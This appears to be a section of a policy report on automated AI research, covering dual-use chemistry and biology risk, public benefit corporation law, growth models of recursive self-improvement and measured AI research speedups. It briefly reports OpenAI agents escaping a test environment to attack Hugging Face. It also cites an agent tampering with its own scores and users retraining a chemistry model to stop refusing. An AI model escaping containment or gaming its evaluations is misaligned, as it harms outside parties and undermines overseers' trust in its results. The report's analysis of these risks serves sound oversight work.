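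### Dangerous biology and chemistry

A system that can find a medicine may also be able to find a poison. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that a drug-design program listed 40,000 candidates within six hours when they had it seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The list included known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules, and producing a weapon from a list of predictions would take much more work, as would producing samples of most of the chip materials proposed by computer.

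Making a dangerous substance takes practical skill that is hard to learn from papers, and an automated laboratory could supply some of it to people who lack it. The design work is also getting faster. In a few days, a team of AI agents at Stanford designed 92 small proteins to bind to variants of the COVID-19 virus, which would have taken a person weeks or months. Two of them worked well against both new variants and the original virus. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026), people still had to make and test the proteins and decide which of the agents' suggestions were practical. People doing this work can also notice that a request is dangerous, so a fully automated laboratory would need another way to detect dangerous requests.

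FutureHouse has published one safeguard in detail. It trained ether0, a chemistry model it released in 2025, to refuse requests involving chemicals on the two most restrictive lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and questions about making explosives or poisons. But anyone can download ether0, and skilled users can retrain it to stop refusing. FutureHouse argued that the model gives little more help than a web search with the practical side of making these substances. That argument will weaken if such models start directing robots.

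Many companies that make DNA to order provide another check by screening orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025, a Microsoft-led team (Wittmann et al.) reported in *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. A laboratory that makes its own DNA would have to do this screening itself.

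Lila's published promises to Amazon cover who owns the discoveries and who may see them. A similar promise not to misuse the laboratory, with someone to enforce it, would become more important as more companies gain access. Lila can inspect the experiments in its own buildings, but Amazon plans to let drug, chemical and energy companies run Lila's technology in their own cloud accounts from the second half of 2027. Amazon and Lila would then have to decide who checks what those customers make.

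## What a public benefit corporation is bound to do

Discovery Loop, Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are all public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. The law lets them decide how much that purpose counts. It protects directors who slow research to make it safer, and usually those who refuse to.

### The Delaware statute

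Delaware, the legal home of most large listed American companies, has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any good effect, or reduction in harm, for people or communities other than the shareholders, including scientific and technological benefits.

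The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of everyone the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. The statute does not rank or weight these interests. Under its safe harbour, directors have done their duty if a decision was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not in itself give a director a conflict of interest, which matters at start-ups, where founders often sit on the board and hold much of the stock.

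At least once every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses how to measure progress and assesses the result. No outsider has to audit the statement, and the company can keep it private unless its charter or bylaws require publication. Discovery Loop could probably wait until August 2028 to send its first statement, five months after OpenAI's March 2028 target, by which it hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

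Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for its Nasdaq listing in November. *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion at that price. Two per cent of that would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, and 24,097 shares are enough to meet it. Discovery Loop is private, so plaintiffs there would need the full 2%, worth $200 million at the lower of the two valuations reported in the press.

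Customers, neighbours and the general public have no such right, because the company's public benefit purpose does not give its directors a duty to them. People the company injures may still have a claim under other laws, such as negligence law, but usually only after the harm has happened.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require a supermajority of shareholders to approve this, but removed the requirement in 2020, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains. The board can now propose an ordinary charter amendment, which passes if holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. A company that wants to make the status harder to give up has to write a higher threshold into its charter.

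### What the first major court case decided

The statute produced almost no case law in its first 13 years, until a July 2026 ruling in a dispute over MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. Early in 2025 MPower was short of cash and about to break the terms of its loans. Two of its lenders offered a rescue that let them turn their debt into shares at $2.25 each, although investors had paid $15.50 in 2021. The deal could raise the two lenders' stake from about 25% to 85%. Owners of more than half the stock demanded a shareholder vote, and the chief executive and the company's lawyer recommended one, but a committee of three directors approved the deal without one. Shareholders with about 30% of the stock sued, and the judge dismissed the case.

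In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who sell control of the company must try to get the best price reasonably available. The judge held that this duty cannot bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, because they have to balance price against other interests. He left open whether courts should examine such sales more strictly than other decisions.

The safe harbour decided the case. The plaintiffs accepted that the three directors were disinterested, but argued that they had not searched hard enough for a better offer. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), the judge reasoned that even under stricter review, plaintiffs would have to show that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, and these plaintiffs had complained only about the price. They also could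 not show that the deal was one no sensible person would have approved. The judge took that to mean a deal in which the company received essentially nothing, and MPower had received money it urgently needed.

Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the ruling. The plaintiffs had conceded a great deal and had not asked to see the company's records before suing, and a higher court may disagree. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes the public benefit corporation form will protect a mission, because the court never had to decide whether the rescue was good for students.

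### How it differs from a nonprofit and a B Corp

A public benefit corporation can pay out all its profits, and no public official has the job of checking whether it serves its stated purpose. A nonprofit, by contrast, has no shareholders and cannot pay its profits to private owners, and state attorneys general can usually act if its directors misuse charitable assets.

"B Corp" is a private certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that reviews companies' social and environmental practices. It gives customers some outside information about a company. Public benefit corporation is a legal status that changes what a company's directors may do. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a company with this status does not need the B Corp certificate, and B Lab cannot enforce the Delaware statute.

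### Discovery Loop, Thinking Machines Lab and companies without a known status

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which advised on the launch, identifies Discovery Loop as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Dean also mentions this status in his December post, where he says the company aims to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster". Neither the post nor the home page quotes the charter, so the legally binding text may differ from Dean's wording.

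Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, is also a public benefit corporation that does not post its charter on its website. The Information reported in 2025 that Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of the other directors combined. If so, she can largely decide how to strike the balance.

Recursive, Mirendil and Periodic Labs do not call themselves public benefit corporations in their launch announcements. They are probably ordinary companies, but a public benefit corporation can leave the label out of its name if it notifies the people who receive its shares of its status. The companies' charters would show whether they are public benefit corporations, and anyone can request them from the state. Willison (2026) describes how Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter this way.

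### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, committed it to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this wording with the even broader "the long term benefit of humanity". To give the purpose more force, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the directors but gain nothing if the share price rises.

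The trust has less power than this suggests. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that its five trustees elect three of the seven directors, and other shareholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control has to agree. If the trust and the founders disagreed, the deciding vote would therefore belong to a director both had accepted.

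Anthropic's seven co-founders also jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the voting power on most matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Google and Amazon own shares without votes. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will gain control only when enough founders have left. Before the company published the prospectus, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

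Anthropic's restraint thus depends mainly on seven people who also run the company. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they would personally lose less by forgoing profit. They still have some incentive to pursue it, because the causes they support will receive more if the shares do well.

In its share-offering documents, Anthropic warns investors that, because of its structure, it may act against their financial interests, even in the long run, and that the board may not settle conflicts in shareholders' favour. These warnings make it harder for an investor to complain later, but they do not oblige the board to put the mission first. As thezvi reads the same prospectus, recursive self-improvement is central to Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A board that believed this could treat faster AI research as necessary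 for both profit and the mission.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to accept its restructuring in October 2025. The restructuring created OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation controlled by the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The corporation's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) "benefits all of humanity".

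OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) goes well beyond the statute. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must publish a report on its mission every year. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the mission or who controls the company. A court in San Francisco can rule on disputes about the agreement.

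The weakness is that nearly the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's. At first, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the only foundation director who was not also on the company's board. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be outside the company's board. Ten months later OpenAI had not named the second, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The foundation can also choose to give up the special shares that secure its control.

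Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Kolter later gave some evidence to the contrary when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that his committee had formally requested delays to two models and had met no resistance. He did not give the reasons, so it is hard to tell how much those delays cost the company.

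Another problem is that even a strict duty on directors does little if employees make the important choices before the matter reaches them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about these decisions in time.

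### xAI and the ease of leaving

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under the law of Nevada, which has its own version of the form. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* discussed the choice as a strategy with both risks and rewards. In August 2025 CNBC reported in *Elon Musk's xAI secretly dropped its benefit corporation status while fighting OpenAI* that the company had ended the status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly abandoning its own public mission.

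The change attracted no attention for more than a year. A company with one dominant owner can make such a change easily, since that owner's votes may be enough. The public also can't object to a change it hasn't noticed. OpenAI would find it much harder, because its foundation has to approve any change to the mission and give California advance notice. At Anthropic, the position of the founders and the trust matters more than the Delaware default.

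### A three-month delay

Suppose a private Delaware public benefit corporation has built a system that finds improvements to AI models twice as fast as its current system. Its safety staff want three months to test whether the new system's agents tamper with their own scores, as one agent did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. The delay would cost about $150 million in sales, and a competitor might launch first.

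The board may choose the delay if it decides that protecting people whom a faulty system might harm is worth the lost sales. The safe harbour applies if the directors studied the matter and had no personal stake in the outcome. A shareholder could not win merely by showing that the tests cost more than they were worth.

Directors of an ordinary corporation would usually be safe too. Judges rarely second-guess business decisions, and the board could argue that an unsafe product would eventually cost shareholders more than $150 million. The legal form matters most when directors believe the delay is right even though shareholders will lose money in the long run. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge cancelled a takeover defence at the classified-advertising company craigslist because its directors had adopted it to preserve the site's community-minded culture rather than to increase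 the value of the shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation could defend such a motive openly.

But the board may also launch at once. The statute requires directors to consider the people affected, which in practice means finding out what could go wrong, how likely it is and what three months of testing would reveal. It does not require them to do any testing. If they looked at the evidence and honestly concluded that an early launch would do more good than harm, a court would almost certainly not overturn their decision.

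A board that never asked about the risks would be more exposed to liability, though perhaps not by much. The MPower ruling suggests that, at least in some cases, plaintiffs must show that directors were uninformed about all three interests they have to balance. Directors who had carefully studied the profits and the scientific benefits but ignored the dangers might use this reasoning in their defense. It would be odd for that defense to succeed under a law that tells directors to balance all three, but no court has yet decided the question.

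Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the stock could sue under the balancing duty. They could object to the delay or to the lack of one. A worried employee with a few shares would need other shareholders to join the suit, and an outside safety researcher could not sue. The MPower shareholders waited almost a year for a decision, so a three-month dispute might be over long before a judge ruled on it, unless the court agreed to hear it urgently.

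Money damages are also unlikely. Many charters exempt directors from paying damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under the statute, a failure to balance the interests is not considered disloyal or in bad faith if there was no conflict of interest. The plaintiffs' best hope would be a court order to reconsider the launch.

The same decision should go differently at OpenAI. If it counted as a safety issue, the directors would have to ignore the $150 million, and Kolter's committee could stop the release by itself. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it should extend to a research system that OpenAI used only internally. However, Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security".

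### When the public benefit is speed

The wording of the public benefit matters in the same example. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI "responsibly", so its directors could treat three months of testing as part of the mission. Discovery Loop's published aim is to make the benefits of science and technology arrive much faster. If its charter has similar wording, the same delay would appear to work against the public benefit as well as the shareholders' returns.

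Discovery Loop's directors could still choose to wait. They must also consider people affected by the company's conduct, including anyone a faulty system could harm. And they could argue that the aim is to deliver the *benefits* of science, which a dangerous system would put at risk. An accident that led governments to restrict automated research might set the field back by years.

But each of these arguments has a plausible reply. Patients waiting for a medicine are also affected by the company's conduct, and a three-month delay could leave some of them without treatment. A director who wanted to launch could appeal to the public interest as sincerely as one who wanted to wait. Critics of an ordinary company can say that its board is putting profit before people, but that criticism is harder to make when the company's public purpose is speed, because its leaders may believe that moving quickly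 is the ethical choice.

For this reason the form does little to stop AI capabilities from advancing faster than safety tests. The duty to pursue scientific progress does not distinguish between speeding up a search for better solar cells and speeding up the development of the AI that runs the search, and Discovery Loop intends to begin with AI development.

### Does the form restrain companies?

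Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, is among the best-known legal defenders of benefit corporations. In *Making It Easier for Directors to "Do the Right Thing"?* (2014), he argued that they could give directors real room to serve people other than shareholders, but acknowledged that shareholders would still hold the power. The MPower judge cited his view that the statute frees directors from having to seek only the highest price when selling a company.

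Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the value of this freedom with the sale of Twitter. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, he says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he would be a bad owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. The same protection could matter if a company with a powerful research system received a huge offer from a buyer that planned to remove the system's safeguards.

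Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, also law professors, are more sceptical. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), they examined the purpose statements of the most economically significant public benefit corporations and found most too vague and aspirational to have legal force. The AI companies' charters fit that description. It is hard to imagine what evidence would prove in court that Anthropic had failed to serve humanity's long-term benefit, or that Discovery Loop had not made science fast enough.

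Enforcement is also weak. Shareholders benefit when a company earns more, so they have little reason to sue it for being too careless with the public unless that threatens their investment. Anthropic's listing may change this slightly, because a foundation or campaign group could now meet the threshold for suing by itself if it bought $2 million of stock. It would still have to overcome the safe harbour, and investors who think Anthropic is too cautious can meet the threshold in the same way.

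Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes expensive. OpenAI faced something like that test in September 2026, when it scrapped a new model's release over security concerns. The decision is consistent with its duty to ignore profit in safety matters, but OpenAI also had to protect its reputation after the Hugging Face attack, and an ordinary company might have done the same.

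The statute lets a company bind itself more tightly. Discovery Loop could add safety to its stated benefit, publish its progress report every year and have an independent body check it. It could also copy OpenAI's rule that directors must disregard profit when they decide on safety, but its directors would also need to disregard the pressure to do science faster. Shareholders with a bare majority of the votes could later remove any of these provisions unless the charter required a larger vote.

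## When faster research would keep accelerating

Automating research can speed up a laboratory's progress once, after which it settles at the faster pace. It can also make each improvement bring the next one sooner. Economists study the difference with a simple growth model, in which acceleration depends mainly on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. A doubles when a new method can train a model to the same level of ability with half the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking A by the time it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2. Better methods cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

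Let R be the research effort. In the standard model, which comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on innovation, A grows at the rate

k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but λ is usually lower because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

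With a constant number of human researchers and a β of 0.5, each doubling of A would take 41% longer than the last. AI companies have kept up their pace by adding staff and chips every year.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If models become cheaper to run as fast as they become cheaper to train, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. R therefore doubles whenever A does. If λ is 0.6, the extra effort speeds up progress by 52%. What happens next depends on β:

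| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Effect of twice the effort | 52% faster | 52% faster |
| Effect of harder ideas | 29% slower | 41% slower |
| Time for the next doubling | 7% less | 11% more |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

Progress speeds up only if λ/β is greater than 1. When β is 0.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would take no more than about 15 years. The model therefore predicts infinite efficiency by then, which is impossible, so some limit must stop the process earlier. A few limits are already close. For example, Recursive's kernels reached an average of 75% of the hardware's estimated maximum speed, so they can get only about a third faster.

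Automated research could still be fast with a λ/β below 1. If automation made research ten times as fast at the start, the model with β at 0.75 would complete its ten doublings in 20 months instead of 16.7 years. Progress would slow throughout, but people would still have less than two years to deal with a thousandfold improvement.

### Estimates of λ/β

Researchers can estimate λ/β without knowing λ or β separately. If A has been growing at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues assume that A and R have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of about 1, the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down.

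Other estimates of software progress would raise or lower the ratio substantially. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that A rises tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, which would make the ratio about 2.1 if effort triples each year. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that A rises 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones, which would give ratios of about 0.8 and 0.4 on the same assumption. The growth of R is also uncertain, because companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

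Studies of other software help only a little. *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts the ratio at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep public records of their tests. But an AI model may have more or less room for improvement than a chess program.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for λ/β in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They guessed that there was a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that half of the inputs to one of their estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and that readers might mistake formal calculations for evidence. This is a fair criticism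 of the percentages, but the range of published estimates still supports the weaker claim that λ/β could be above 1.

### When AI does only part of the research

The calculation so far assumes that AI does everything. If it does a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would still take 20 days, only five times as fast.

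For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's faster code barely shortened Gemini's training. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" in which agents rapidly improve the parts of the software that are easy to test, until the other parts account for most of the cost. Agents may also use up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but so far takes only the low-hanging fruit. This description fits Autoresearch, whose gains on Nanochat slowed after the first two days.

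The best reply is that AI may become able to do a larger share of the work. If that share rises from 80% to 95%, the maximum speedup rises from 5 times to 20 times, and at 99% it is 100 times. Hindustan Times summarises a scenario of this kind from a January 2026 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In that scenario, research productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, and the faster progress soon removes tasks that were at first hard to automate.

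For research to keep accelerating, AI must keep getting better at the remaining tasks, including those that people find hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration may come first, in which AI gets much better at optimising software and solving mathematical problems but improves more slowly at messier work. They also say this acceleration could broaden if an agent that is only trying to raise its scores discovers a method that lets models learn new skills from very little data.

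### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

The disagreement about compute matters most for a software-only explosion. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, points out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more, but a laboratory's supply of chips for experiments would not grow in proportion.

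Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose research effort depends equally on the number of researchers, L, and the compute for experiments, E:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of L × E. If L rises a thousandfold while E stays the same, and λ is 0.6 as before, the results are:

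| σ | Increase in research effort | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments need no compute | 1,000 times | 63 times |
| 2 | 266 times | 29 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 7.9 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |

If σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Scarce experiments also make it harder for progress to keep accelerating. At a σ of 1, doubling the number of researchers raises R by only 41%, so λ/β would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, and effort depends on researchers in the same proportion, λ/β would have to exceed 3 rather than 2.

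Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at whether the companies bought more compute per researcher when compute became cheaper relative to salaries. The companies did so readily, and the estimate of σ was about 2.6, which suggests that researchers and compute can replace each other fairly well.

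Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at the scale of a leading model. Each such experiment required far more compute in 2024 than in 2014 because the largest models had grown so much. On this measure, their estimate of σ fell to about zero, which would mean extra researchers are almost useless without more experiments. The data come from only four companies and from years when people did nearly all the research. In a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call the results inconclusive.

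The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about how large a useful experiment must be. If small experiments are good enough, more efficient software both provides more AI researchers and lets each chip run more experiments. If experiments have to use as much compute as the largest training runs, more efficient software does not increase the number that can be run.

Researchers at Epoch AI have collected much of the evidence that experiments matter. Josh You estimated that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into the final training of released models, and the rest went into experiments and other unreleased training. This shows that OpenAI valued experiments highly, but it doesn't show that the company needed to run so many. It might have run fewer with a million cheap researchers to choose them carefully.

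Davidson has argued, in favour of a software-only explosion, that a huge automated workforce could design more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failing ones early. Weight sharing in neural architecture search is a precedent.

The best reply comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that recent methods help large models much more than small ones, so an agent that tested ideas only on small models might miss the most valuable ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which a model's capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

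But the past may be a poor guide, because researchers who expect more compute every year have little reason to look for methods that work best without it. A laboratory whose supply of chips stopped growing might look for such methods and find them, though nobody knows how many exist.

An experiment could settle part of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute. To save money, it could use AI agents in place of the extra researchers. A survey would be even cheaper. The company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. None of the leading companies has published the results of such a trial or survey.

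### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI already contributes enough to research to sustain acceleration while people still do some of the work. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Doubling a model's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. If λ/β is 1, progress keeps accelerating only if those 4.5 points more than double the research effort. The threshold is therefore about 15% more effort per point. To meet it, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored one point higher, would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

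The actual gain has probably been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than that model. In a 2026 survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, and they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself.

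This is the most useful attempt so far to compare the theory with data, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year, λ/β is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the 9% estimate exceeds. If staff had become only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, below even the lower threshold. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the second doubling of productivity came within the last 4.5 points, the feedback had already reached the 15% threshold by the end of the period.

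Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that each point's effect is probably growing. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration", because the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming. METR later investigated Anthropic and, in a passage quoted by thezvi, reported finding no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

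Forecasters were more doubtful before most of this evidence appeared. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that progress, measured by the combined growth of software efficiency and training compute, would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

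### Chips, money and the time each round takes

Assuming a fixed supply of chips is useful for studying software, but AI companies keep buying more. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or helps produce more chips. The software loop could start first because it needs no new factories. The other two take longer but could overcome a shortage of compute.

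*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines loops of this kind with an economic one, in which AI raises output and the extra money pays for more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

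That condition is hard to meet. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI research could outgrow the economy that pays for it. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. High-quality training data may also run short, although AI can help to produce more of it.

The simulation's result is consistent with the finding that today's loops are too weak. The simulation models a future in which software research needs no people, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI helps the people who do that research now. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, is an author of both papers.

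In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that infinite growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He says these models leave out the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In the growth model above, a small improvement immediately helps with the next, but in practice a company may have to train a new AI model before its research agents get any better.

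Suppose training each generation takes three months, and that the first generation doubles software efficiency, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. Efficiency would be 64 times higher after nine months and about a thousand times higher after a year. This is faster than exponential growth, but efficiency never becomes infinite in a finite time, because each generation still takes three months to train. The example isn't reassuring about safety, but it suggests that training time could be a more important limit than λ/β, and governments could measure it much more easily.

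### The September 2026 warning

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote GovAI's paper and are among the people best placed to know how research is changing inside the companies. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that they signed in a personal capacity. Their employers would gain if people believed that their technology was about to become enormously powerful, but their co-authors Hinton and Bengio do not work for such companies, and the paper calls for more supervision of those companies.

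The paper makes a stronger claim than Cunningham and colleagues do. It says preliminary evidence suggests that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less, despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. But it also acknowledges that limited hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of full automation could slow or prevent this acceleration.

Sceptics can reply that this argument shows only what could happen, since we can infer little from the number of AI researchers unless we know λ, β and σ. The best answer in the paper is that governments cannot wait for those numbers, because preparing might take longer than the acceleration itself. This is a good argument for starting to prepare, even for someone who thinks an explosion unlikely, but it does not show that one is likely. Expensive measures would need better evidence than cheap ones,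 such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does.

Better evidence may come slowly, because accelerating progress would at first look much like progress that is leveling off. The experts at the workshop behind the Georgetown report disagreed about which to expect, and the report warns that new data may not settle the matter. In the growth model, if the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, the second takes about 11 months when β is 0.5 and 13 months when it is 0.75. Nearly two years after full automation, the two cases would differ by only about two months, too little to detect reliably when estimates of yearly progress range from 1.5 times to 10 times.

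## How much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. METR reached this conclusion after working inside the company for eleven weeks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. OpenAI has published figures on how well its agents do research tasks, but those figures do not measure how much faster its models are improving.

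Claims that AI "speeds up research" can refer to two ratios. The acceleration factor is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period. The other ratio is the current rate divided by what it would be now if the researchers had no AI. A lucky discovery or rapid hiring would raise the first ratio but not the second. METR estimated the acceleration factor and then judged how much of the acceleration came from AI.

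### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The team held about 15 interviews on many topics, but not the most sensitive ones. According to a list quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, headcount, spending on AI agents and records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

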